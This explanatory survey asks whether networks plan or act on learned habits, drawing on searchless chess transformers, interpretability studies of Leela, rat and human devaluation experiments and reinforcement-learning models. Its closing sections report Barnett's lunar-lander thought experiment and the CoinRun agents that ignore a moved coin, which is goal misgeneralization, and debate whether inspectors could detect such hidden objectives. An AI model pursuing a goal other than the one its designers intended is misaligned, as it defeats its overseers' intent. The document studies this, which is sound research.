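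Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons why the network's rating is higher against people than against programs. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on into endings that the network handles badly. People and programs on Lichess rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. The network also makes occasional tactical mistakes, according to a chess master who examined some of the games, and programs may punish these more severely. The researchers limit their claim about the network's strength to play against people.

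The rating also comes only from fast games. Human opponents would have more time to calculate in slower games, but the network would do no more computation per move. Its rating in slow games would therefore probably be lower, and would be a better test of how far the network can replace planning.

### Stronger networks since 2024

Ratings for these networks depend heavily on the opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) tested Ruoss and colleagues' three main networks against Stockfish and rated the smallest 2403, the middle one 2584 and the largest 2505. The smallest scored 378 points above its tournament rating and the middle one overtook the largest, so small differences between published ratings mean little.

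The same study includes a network called ChessLFM, which can play directly or with its own search to a depth of three. The search raised its rating from 1687 to 2001 but increased the time per move from 24 to 759 milliseconds. In direct matches against the searching version, the study's own three networks did about as well or slightly better without search. A better-trained network can evidently match a weaker one that uses a shallow search.

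Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the Leela team's transformers outperform their own at a similar size while using less computation. The newest version, described in *Chessformer* (2026), has 191 million parameters. Its developers tested it without search and then put it into the full Leela engine, which finished ahead of Stockfish and other engines in several elite tournaments. Engine developers therefore still use search, and they use the best searchless networks to strengthen it.

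*Beyond Search-Imitation* identifies two problems with training a searchless player on games by a player that searches. Leela's policy network learns to predict how often the search program examined each move, but the most examined move may not be the best one for a player that cannot search on its next turn. The training data also consist of positions that a searching player reaches. A network playing alone makes different mistakes and can drift into positions that those data seldom include. To address both problems, the researchers continued training the network on games it played against itself without search.

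### Positions that never occurred in training

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested how such a network handles unfamiliar positions. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to imitate Stockfish's choices, using Ruoss and colleagues' data with about 2.5 million positions removed. In these positions, a player had either more pieces of some type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both can occur in real games, but only after a pawn promotes.

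The network gives one move in a single run, and no program checks whether the move is legal. The researchers compared its choices with those of a stronger Stockfish search:

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 79.5% |
| Puzzles with the excluded piece combinations | 99.6% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
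| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 39.5% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 45.5% |
| Starting positions from Chess960 | 96.5% | 22.7% | 52.2% |
| Artificial boards with many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start. Its starting positions offer only about 20 legal moves, many of them almost equally good, so matching Stockfish's first choice is partly luck. The network does much better than choosing legal moves at random, which would match Stockfish's first choice about 5% of the time and fall within its top three about 15% of the time.

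The artificial boards contain up to 15 white knights and four white rooks. The network still usually plays a legal move, but its move is among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. Most of these boards have dozens of legal moves, so this may be no better than choosing a legal move at random.

The network has therefore learned how the pieces move in a way that carries over to boards unlike any in its training data, but its judgement of which moves are good carries over much less well. Mészáros and colleagues found that in full games of Chess960 it adapted its strategy to some extent but was weaker than programs that search, though the gap was smaller against people on Lichess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) is harsher, reporting that Ruoss and colleagues' own network falls close to amateur level in Chess960. The same passage gives that network's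 rating at ordinary chess as 2750 instead of 2895, so the comparison needs some caution.

### Looking ahead inside the network

A network that plays without a search program may still search internally. Each run passes through many layers of computation, and training determines what those layers do. Ruoss and colleagues note that a deeper network might carry out more steps of a repeated calculation. When they varied the number of layers but kept the number of parameters the same, puzzle accuracy rose from 54.7% with two layers to 81.3% with 16, then fell slightly to 79.5% with 32. This fits step-by-step calculation, but many other kinds of computation also benefit from depth, and the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one.

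Jenner, Kapur and colleagues directly examined the internal computation of a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and attention heads pass information between squares. The final score of a move depends only on the activations of the squares where it starts and ends.

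They began with 900,000 puzzles and kept the roughly 22,500 that this network solved but a weaker one did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows Black's reply. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

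The first experiment tested this with a method called activation patching:

1. The researchers ran the network on the puzzle.
2. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that strongly affected this network's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran the network again and recorded its activations.
3. They returned to the original puzzle, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
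4. They measured how much the probability of the correct move fell.

Replacing the activations on the target square of the future move (h4 in the example) in one of the middle layers reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Replacing the activations on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square that the researchers had changed and the target of the first move, reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

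In the second experiment, the researchers studied an attention head that often carries information from the target square of the future move to that of the immediate move. They set the number that controls this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this reduced the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 numbers in the same head to zero had a much smaller effect.

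Other heads track the squares that particular pieces, such as knights, can reach. When the researchers stopped the relevant heads from carrying information away from the future move's target square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles they tested. The network seems to use these heads partly to work out the consequences of a future move.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained a probe, a small program that predicts a particular fact from the network's activations. It identified the target square of the future move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a network with random parameters. This result alone would show only that the information is present, but the other experiments show that the network also uses it.

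Jenner and colleagues call this look-ahead rather than search. They followed a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. They also chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, so the results are weak evidence of how it handles ordinary positions. They do not have a full description of the network's algorithm.

### Comparing lines of play

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these experiments to longer lines on the same network. Information about the fifth move affected the choice of the first in most types of puzzle. A probe could also find traces of the seventh move, but with low accuracy, and Cruz thinks this is close to the network's limit.

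Cruz also looked at 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, each with a probability of about one half. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, as one would expect of a system that weighs plans by their consequences. But the mechanisms differed greatly between types of position, with some heads mattering mainly when checkmate was near and others when it was not. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern matching.

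In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the computation of a newer Leela network into simpler features and identified which of them contributed to each move. The network processed different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the error to features that gave too much weight to defence around a pawn on g2.

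A program that tried every legal move and checked for mate could not make this mistake. Any comparison inside the network is less reliable here than a search one move deep.

### Solutions that the network finds and then rejects

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a systematic version of this failure. They recorded the move that the network studied by Jenner and colleagues would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. On 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer gave the correct move but the final output was wrong. The network solved 23,601 puzzles selected with the same filters, so these failures are common.

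Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the failed puzzles and again found that the network represented the correct future moves and that these representations influenced its output. But in 87.3% of these puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Its later layers tended to favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move, it solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles.

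The last layer, where most of these errors arise, also makes the network much stronger overall. In ordinary play, the network's rating was 2268 with that layer and 1670 when the researchers left it out. Sandmann and colleagues think this preference for safety suits most positions in the training data but causes errors in rare ones.

A search corrects most of the errors. When the researchers ran the kind of search that had supplied the policy network's training targets, it examined the correct move most often in 99.4% of the failed puzzles. In 97.0% of the failed puzzles, the network's own estimate of the result was higher after the correct move than after the move the policy had chosen, so comparing positions one move ahead would have ruled out most of the wrong choices. The policy had not learned to use all the information available in the same network.

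These results cast doubt on a simple division between search and reflex. The network calculates parts of future lines, apparently including alternatives, but learned preferences can override the result. It is closer to internal search than a table of moves is, though nobody has shown that it scores complete plans against an objective and consistently chooses the best.

Designers can also train a "searchless" player to search internally. The system in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025), for example, learns to plan ahead without an explicit search program.

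### Collections of heuristics

Some networks combine many rough rules to solve problems that seem to call for an algorithm. Sandmann and colleagues cite Nikankin and others (2025), who found that language models do arithmetic this way. For example, one rule might respond when the answer to a sum lies between 150 and 159, and another when it ends in 6. Neither rule can add, but together they give 156. With enough such rules, a network could answer most arithmetic questions correctly without using anything like the written method taught in schools.

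A chess network could work similarly, with rules for recognizing forks, pins and exposed kings. Such rules would be enough to explain strong play on positions the network has never seen, because they can apply there too. They explain the patching experiments less easily, since recognizing the current arrangement does not obviously require passing information from a future move's square to the present move's square. But a rule could also cover a short sequence, such as "sacrifice here, then mate there", and a large enough collection of those rules might produce much of the same evidence.

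*LLMs as Giant Lookup-Tables of Shallow Circuits*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, applies a similar idea to language models in general. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as today's to be relentless optimizers, and the post tries to explain why they don't seem to be. It proposes that a model contains a huge number of small circuits, each of which performs only a few steps in sequence, and that the model quickly selects circuits that suit the input and combines their results.

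This is not strictly a lookup table, because the stored items are procedures that still have to compute an answer. The author's evidence is also informal. Language models often seem to try one strategy after another without learning much from the details of each failure, and their misbehaviour tends to look opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The author concedes that long written reasoning allows many more steps in sequence, which complicates the theory.

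Several readers accepted the description but rejected the conclusions. One pointed out that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics and have limited short-term memory, yet still pursue goals. Another argued that simple circuits can in principle be combined into almost any program, so the simplicity of the parts does not limit what the whole can do. Others corrected the claim that a model can pass only a few bits from one word to the next, since later steps can also use internal results from earlier ones. Another critic thought the post drew sweeping claims about the limits of current AI from a vague model.

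The second objection seems the strongest. A conventional search program also consists of simple operations, and it is a search because of how they fit together. Finding heuristics inside a network therefore doesn't rule out search, unless the heuristics can be shown to account for all of the network's behaviour.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) compares language models to lookup tables only in terms of performance. On this theory, a model will succeed at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. The standard example is chess with slightly altered rules, which should hurt a model's play more than a person's. Testing the theory requires a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. Mészáros and colleagues' chess network illustrates the difficulty, because boards crowded with knights were similar enough to its training data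 for it to find legal moves but not good ones.

### Search spread over several runs

A network may also search over a series of runs even if it doesn't search within any single run. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a small transformer that looks for a goal hidden at the end of one branch of a tree. At each step, the network receives the record of all earlier steps and moves either down a branch or back up. One attention head tracks the branches already tried, and the other detects a dead end and triggers a retreat.

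The researchers proved that training with a reward only for reaching the goal can produce this method, and that a network trained on trees one and two levels deep also succeeds on deeper ones. Each run of the network chooses only the next step, but the runs together carry out a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end before trying another. The search depends on the record that the surrounding program feeds back to the network. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network receives no such record, so it cannot continue a search from one move to the next.

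"Without search" therefore describes the program around a network, and one can check it by reading that program's code. Even this description needs qualifying for Ruoss and colleagues' program, which compares all legal moves and sometimes calls Stockfish. Finding out whether the network itself searches requires experiments on its internal computation. The experiments on Leela found look-ahead and some signs of comparison, but they do not establish whether other networks do the same. Jenner and colleagues say only that Ruoss and colleagues' network, which is similar to Leela's in architecture and strength, may have learned to do something similar.

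## Habits in animals and people

A hungry rat may press a lever because it expects food and wants it. It may also press only because pressing in that box has produced food before. While the food stays attractive, the rat behaves the same way in either case. Psychologists therefore make the food unattractive and see whether the rat keeps pressing.

Drummond and Niv (2024) contrast the psychologists Edward Thorndike's and Edward Tolman's explanations of learned behavior. In Thorndike's account, reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, and the animal need not have the reward in mind when it acts. A habit of this kind is an amortized policy, because the animal found the response earlier by trial and error. In Tolman's account, the animal learns that an action leads to an outcome, so it should respond less if it stops wanting the outcome or if the action stops producing it.

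### The devaluation test

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe an early experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one type of pellet, either sugar or grain. They also received the other type from time to time, whatever they did.
2. The experimenters took the lever away. They let the rats eat one type of pellet and then made them ill, until the rats refused it.
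3. They put the lever back and counted presses, without delivering any food.

The rats pressed less if the spoiled pellet was the one they had worked for than if it was the free one.

Because the lever was absent in the second stage, no rat ever pressed it and got a pellet it disliked. If presses had produced food in the third stage, the rats could have learned from the bad pellets to stop pressing, and the test would not have shown what they knew beforehand. With the free pellets as a comparison, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, since all the rats had been ill and had lost their taste for one food.

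The rats therefore knew what pressing produced and used that knowledge, but they did not stop pressing altogether. In a later comment included in the lecture slides *minor action puzzle*, Dickinson said that some of the pressing seemed unaffected by devaluation, and that he and his colleagues suspected it was habitual.

Long training makes this part much larger. Adams reported in 1982 that after extensive training, rats kept pressing for food they no longer wanted.

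### Schedules and choices

The reward schedule, as well as repetition, affects whether a habit forms. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues gave some rats ratio training and others interval training, and matched the groups so that a press was equally likely to produce food in both. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio group. The result was the same when they matched the groups on food per minute instead.

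Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to how the food supply varies with the rate of pressing. If B is the number of presses per minute and Y the number of rewards per minute, a ratio schedule gives

Y = nB

where n is the chance that a press pays off. A common formula for interval schedules is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. Suppose n is 1/10, t is one minute and a is 1. Going from 20 presses a minute to 40 raises the ratio rat's income from 2 pellets a minute to 4, but the interval rat's only from 0.95 to 0.98. The interval rat has little evidence that its pressing makes a difference.

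Dickinson argued in 1985 that long training works in a similar way, with repetition causing habits only indirectly. A practised rat presses the lever at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences how the food varies with its behaviour.

Giving rats a choice also protects them from forming habits. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats with two levers, one for grain and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules. These rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when only one lever was present in the test. Rats that had trained with a single lever and received the other food free were insensitive. This fits Dickinson's explanation, because a rat working at one lever isn't pressing the other and can notice that the other food stops coming.

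### Stored values and predicted consequences

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan described the two kinds of behaviour as two methods of reinforcement learning.

One way an animal can choose actions is caching, also called model-free learning. For each action in each situation, the animal stores a single number, the total reward it can expect in the long run. The number doesn't indicate what kind of reward to expect. The other method is tree search, or model-based learning. The animal stores what each action leads to next, and when it has to act, it chains these predictions together and evaluates the outcomes.

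Suppose a rat can press a lever, which produces grain 80% of the time, or pull a chain, which produces sugar 90% of the time. Grain is worth 10 to the rat and sugar 6. Tree search gives the lever a value of 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the chain a value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. After enough experience, the cache contains the same two numbers. If the rat takes the action with the higher value, it presses the lever under either method.

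Now grain makes the rat ill, and its value falls to 0:

| Method | Value of lever | Value of chain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either, before the illness | 8 | 5.4 | Lever |
| Tree search, afterwards | 0 | 5.4 | Chain |
| Cache, afterwards | 8 | 5.4 | Lever |

The stored value changes only when the rat presses the lever again and gets nothing of value. If each press closes a fifth of the gap between the stored value and the result, the value falls to 6.4 and then to 5.12, and the rat switches to the chain. In a test without food, stored values also fall for rats that still like grain, so researchers compare the groups rather than just checking whether pressing declines.

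A rat that has stored a score for each action still compares two actions, but it reads their scores from memory, as a chess program does when it uses a tablebase. With Thorndike's links between situations and responses, the rat would not even need to compare them.

### Uncertainty as the deciding rule

Daw and colleagues asked why a brain would have both methods and how it would choose between them. They answered that each method is more accurate than the other in some circumstances.

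Caching learns slowly from experience. In the usual experiment, a rat has to press a lever and then put its head into a food tray. Suppose both actions start with a stored value of 0, food is worth 1, and each update closes half the gap. On the first trial, the value of entering the tray rises to 0.5. The value of pressing stays at 0, because its update uses the stored value of entering the tray, which was still 0 when the rat pressed. On the second trial, the value of pressing rises to 0.25 and the value of entering the tray to 0.75. On the third, the value of pressing reaches 0.5. Tree search can connect the press to the food after a single trial.

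Search takes time and memory, so an animal has to leave some paths unexplored. Daw and colleagues represent the resulting errors as noise that accumulates with each step of the search, while reading a stored value adds hardly any noise.

In their model, each system estimates the value of an action and the variance of that estimate, which measures how uncertain it is. The model then uses the value with the smaller variance. If search gives the lever a value of 0.8 with a variance of 0.01, and the cache gives it 0.6 with a variance of 0.02, the model uses 0.8. A higher value makes an action more likely but not certain.

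In simulations, search was more certain early in training. With more training, the cache became more certain about pressing the lever, which is two steps from the food. Search stayed more certain about entering the tray, which is only one step away. It also stayed ahead for both actions when there were two levers or chains for two different foods, because the same amount of experience had to cover more possibilities. (More data would not remove the uncertainty entirely, since the model assumes that the task may change and gradually discounts old experience.)

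This matches what rats do, including the effect of choice. The evidence on tray entry was limited in 2005, and in the experiment that Daw and colleagues show, the effect was significant only when several groups of rats were combined. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports a similar result in mice. After long training, devaluation no longer affected their lever pressing, but it still reduced how much they licked and checked for the reward.

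Brain lesions provide separate evidence for two systems. According to Daw and colleagues, rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but remain sensitive to devaluation even after long training. After damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, even moderately trained rats keep pressing for devalued food. Lesions in a neighbouring area, the infralimbic cortex, make overtrained rats sensitive to devaluation again, so overtraining evidently doesn't erase what they know about the outcome.

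The model's explanation of why control passes from one system to the other is less well supported. Daw and colleagues aimed to explain the general pattern rather than fit exact response rates, and habits appear in their simulations because they assumed that search is noisy. Perez and Dickinson propose that the two systems add their contributions instead of competing.

Some results in rats also depend on details that neither account makes central. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats working for sucrose became less sensitive to devaluation over time, while rats working for grain pellets did not. Both groups pressed at similar rates, but each had only five rats. Training with two responses does not always prevent habits either. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that learned to press two levers, each with its own signal, and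 became insensitive to devaluation. However, both levers led to the same food, so these rats did not have the choice between foods that protected Kosaki and Dickinson's rats from forming habits.

### The successor representation

An animal could also store predictions about where its behaviour leads and work out their value only when it acts. The successor representation does this by storing, for each state, how often the animal can expect to be in every other state later, with less weight on the distant future.

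*Reward Bases* derives it by rearranging the usual formula for long-run value. Let r be the list of immediate rewards in each state, and T the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under the animal's current policy. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. The values of the states are then

V = r + γTr + γ²T²r + …

The terms are the reward now, the reward expected one step later, the reward two steps later, and so on. Taking r outside the brackets gives

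V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …) r = M r

where I stands for the current state itself. The table M is the successor representation. If a reward changes, the animal can put the new number into r and multiply again, with no need to relearn M or to follow a path step by step. But M already has the transitions built into it, so if these change, M is out of date.

A task described in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* separates the two kinds of change. People first see the picture sequence A, B, C, followed by a reward of 10, and the sequence D, E, F, followed by a reward of 1. They then see new sequences that start from B and E. Finally, they choose between A and D, which they have not seen since the first stage.

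In one condition, the rewards swap, so C now leads to 1 and F to 10. In the other, the last pictures swap, so B now leads to F, which still brings 1, and E leads to C, which still brings 10. In both conditions, the better choice changes from A to D.

| Method | At first | After the rewards change | After the transitions change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached values | A | A | A |
| Successor representation | A | D | A |
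| Tree search | A | D | D |

The cache still stores 10 for A. The successor representation stores the fact that A leads to C and combines it with the current reward for C. This gives the right answer when C's reward has changed, but the wrong one when A no longer leads to C, because the new experience corrects the entry for B but not the one for A. Tree search follows the path from A to B to F and finds the smaller reward.

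Momennejad and colleagues (2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* quotes their description of this as a "subtler, more cognitive notion of habit". People who relied only on cached values would fail equally in both conditions, and people who searched perfectly would succeed equally in both. People who used only the successor representation would fail completely when the transitions changed, so anyone who adjusted must have been doing something more. An imperfect search could also produce the result, if people remember a new reward more easily than a new sequence.

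The successor representation also limits what the lever test can prove. Spoiling the food changes a reward but not the transitions, so a rat with a successor representation would immediately press the lever less. Sensitivity to devaluation therefore rules out reliance on cached values alone, but it doesn't show that the rat searches. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* argues that choices that look like planning can come from much the same learning process as cached values, if the brain applies it to a different representation.

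### Attempts to produce habits in people

By 2018, only one published experiment had shown that longer training makes people less sensitive to devaluation. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people for either one day or three to press keys for M&Ms and corn chips. They then let everyone eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but people with three days kept pressing.

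de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, reported five attempts to obtain such an effect, all of which failed:

| Task | Participants | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Press pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
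| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| Press keys for snacks (New York) | 64 | About 1,900 presses in one day | About 8,600 presses over three days |
| Press keys for snacks (Amsterdam) | 51 | About 2,100 presses in one day | About 11,400 presses over three days |

The last two closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure. In the coin experiment, each participant had both lengths of training, with different signals.

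The researchers devalued an outcome by disconnecting one shock electrode, removing one earpiece, announcing that certain coins now subtracted points, or offering people as much of one snack as they wanted. In the shock experiment, responses to the signal for the disconnected electrode fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other signal. People also responded less for devalued outcomes in the other four experiments, and longer training did not reliably change this.

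The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of training length. People with 48 trials per signal differed from those with four, but people with 96 trials did not differ from that group. In the coin experiment and both snack experiments, the data were about four times as likely if training length made no difference as if it did, which is moderate evidence against an effect. The samples were not especially small, since 16 participants in total should have given an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Tricomi and colleagues had reported.

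De Wit and colleagues suggest several reasons for the failures. Tricomi and colleagues' participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, and stress may favour habits. The new participants heard every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want any more of a snack, which may have kept them thinking about the outcome. All five experiments also mixed different responses together, whereas rats usually form habits when they practise a single response. Three days may also be too short to form a habit. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average to form a new one, ranging from 18 to 254.

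Alternatively, the participants may have formed habits that they could easily override. The test can't reveal this, because it shows only the balance between habit and goal-directed control. Someone who keeps responding for a worthless outcome may have a strong habit or poor control over it. This ambiguity affects research on obsessive-compulsive disorder, where patients adjust less well to devaluation than other people. De Wit and colleagues think that the patients' goal-directed control is probably impaired and that their habits may be no stronger than anyone else's.

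Habits are easier to find outside the laboratory. De Wit and colleagues cite a field experiment in which people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema also ate stale popcorn there, but not in a meeting room.

### Later studies

Other groups, including Gera et al. and Pool et al., also failed to replicate the 2009 result. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which lists these failures, reports success with a different method. Participants played a game on their phones during their daily lives, and those who trained for longer became less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who practiced the most and earned the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed, so repetition alone doesn't explain who formed a habit.

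*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* describes a task that produced inflexible responses in about an hour. The task is meant to measure habits separately from people's control over them, which would avoid the main weakness of the devaluation test. However, the researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one experiment and about 30% in another. They have not yet checked whether the results agree with other tests or with people's everyday habits.

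Habits formed in the laboratory may also be easier to break. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* discusses a study in which people trained for five days to respond to a target. Making a specific plan ("if X happens, I will do Y") disrupted the learned response, but the technique did not break smoking habits.

These studies give strong evidence that habits exist, but there is less evidence that cached values explain them in people. De Wit and colleagues cite research in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free learning made no difference. In the phone study, an exploratory analysis linked model-free learning to goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning to neither goal-directed behaviour nor habits. The findings differ on whether model-based learning is related to goal-directed behaviour, but neither links model-free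 learning to habits. The tasks may measure cached values poorly, or human habits may be closer to Thorndike's links between situations and responses, which contain no values.

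## The lunar lander that seeks red ground

A rat with a strong habit may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Stored responses can also fail when the goal has not changed, because training may never have distinguished the intended target from something that always appeared with it. In 2020, Matthew Barnett illustrated this with an imaginary lunar lander.

Barnett had argued that AI safety researchers should not worry only about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve an objective of their own. A system without internal search might also remain capable in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. Readers wanted a concrete example, so he offered the lander.

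### Three rules for landing

In a standard simulated task for reinforcement learning, a program lands a spacecraft by firing its thrusters and earns a reward for landing on the pad. In Barnett's version, a pad is any patch of ground between two flags, but every pad in training is also red. A policy that lands between flags and a policy that lands on red ground earn the same rewards in training, so the rewards don't steer training toward the first.

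Suppose that training produces a policy that relies on colour. The program repeatedly checks where the red ground is and applies one of three rules:

1. If red ground is to the left, fire the left thruster at 45% and the right thruster at 50%.
2. If red ground is to the right, fire the left thruster at 50% and the right thruster at 45%.
3. If red ground is directly below, fire both at 35%.

The uneven thrust in the first two rules pushes the craft towards the red ground. The program considers no alternatives, makes no predictions and computes no scores. It contains no description of a landing pad and no statement that the craft should reach red ground.

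Now the craft arrives somewhere with a red crater to its left and a blue pad to its right. The first rule moves it left, away from the pad. If a disturbance carries it past the crater, the second rule brings it back. Once it is over the crater, the third rule lowers it to the ground. The craft lands in the wrong place by following the same rules that landed it correctly in training.

As written, the rules would steer badly because they don't use the craft's speed. With no air to slow it down, a craft accelerating towards the red ground would pass over it and travel just as far on the other side before stopping, so it would swing back and forth. Extra rules could make it brake as it approaches, and a real controller would also need rules for height and tilt. These rules would improve its landing, but none would require search or help it find the blue pad.

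Barnett first called this outcome catastrophic, then conceded that the craft at least lands safely. He suggested imagining a lunar vehicle that drives off into the crater instead.

Barnett pointed out that the lander detects the red ground correctly, so better information about the terrain would not correct its course. He thought that instead of saying it mistakes the crater for a pad, one could equally well say it has a different goal from its designers. One reader objected that this description also assumes too much, because the lander may not have a goal.

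### Objections from readers

Barnett argued that much more capable agents could have the same structure, a loop that identifies the situation and carries out the actions listed for it. Some of these actions could be complicated subroutines, such as proving a theorem or computing the fastest route to Paris.

Evan Hubinger, first author on "Risks from Learned Optimization", replied that this was optimization with an objective that varies from case to case. He thought such an objective was natural and that his framework already covered it. His description fits an agent whose rules start searches with different objectives, but it fits the three-rule lander less well because each of the lander's rules fixes the thruster settings and leaves nothing to optimize.

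Barnett asked what objective to attribute to a person who has agreed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One can construct an objective to fit this or any other behaviour, even a calculator's, but Barnett thought it would explain no more than the instructions themselves.

The disagreement matters for people who inspect AI systems. Barnett warned that looking for an objective and a search guided by it would miss the lander's error, especially if the rules were nested. Hubinger thought that inspectors could easily read a fixed set of cases, and that most of the difficulty would be in understanding the optimization. He worried more about agents whose objectives change in response to their own optimization, as he thought people's do. Neither tested these claims on a trained system.

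Hubinger also doubted that rules alone could produce abilities robust enough to be seriously dangerous, though he said he was quite uncertain. Another commenter asked why humans had evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked equally well. This commenter also described an agent that searches for whatever action will give it the most grandchildren, and adding two reflexes to it, one for pain and one for attractive mates, hardly makes it a different kind of agent.

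Barnett answered that he had never excluded search from the subroutines. He claimed that the error can lie in the outer rules, which determine what to do in each situation, even if every search those rules trigger works perfectly. The commenter then withdrew the objection as a misreading.

This left the question about evolution unanswered. If the subroutines search, the agent's abilities are not evidence of what rules can achieve without search. The debate also produced no way to measure when an ability is robust enough to be dangerous.

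The lander shows that a system can competently pursue an unintended target without searching. A few rules are enough to land a craft but may not be enough for harder tasks, so the example doesn't establish how far such competence extends.

### A coin at the end of every level

Barnett's lander was imaginary, but researchers soon trained agents that failed in a similar way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

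The agent was a neural network trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 automatically generated levels. It chose each move from the current image alone, with no memory of earlier images.

When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one its designers intended.

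The number of coins collected is a poor guide to what the agent is pursuing, because a moved coin often lies in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later version of the experiment in which an agent trained in the usual way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done better only because it was better at staying alive. It did not seek out the coin, and it kept moving to the right after passing it.

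Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the wall. Their training method uses a second output of the network, called a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached it. An agent that chose its moves by the critic's estimates would have stopped there, but this one passed through the wall in all 114 cases. Its behaviour fits "move right" better than "go to the wall".

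This doesn't prove that the network was free of internal search. Langosco and colleagues say that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimization, and researchers found look-ahead within a single run of Leela's chess network. The lander lacks search by construction but was never trained, and nobody checked how the trained CoinRun agent chooses its moves. The agent may well be a real example of what Barnett described, since running right and jumping over obstacles probably doesn't require search.

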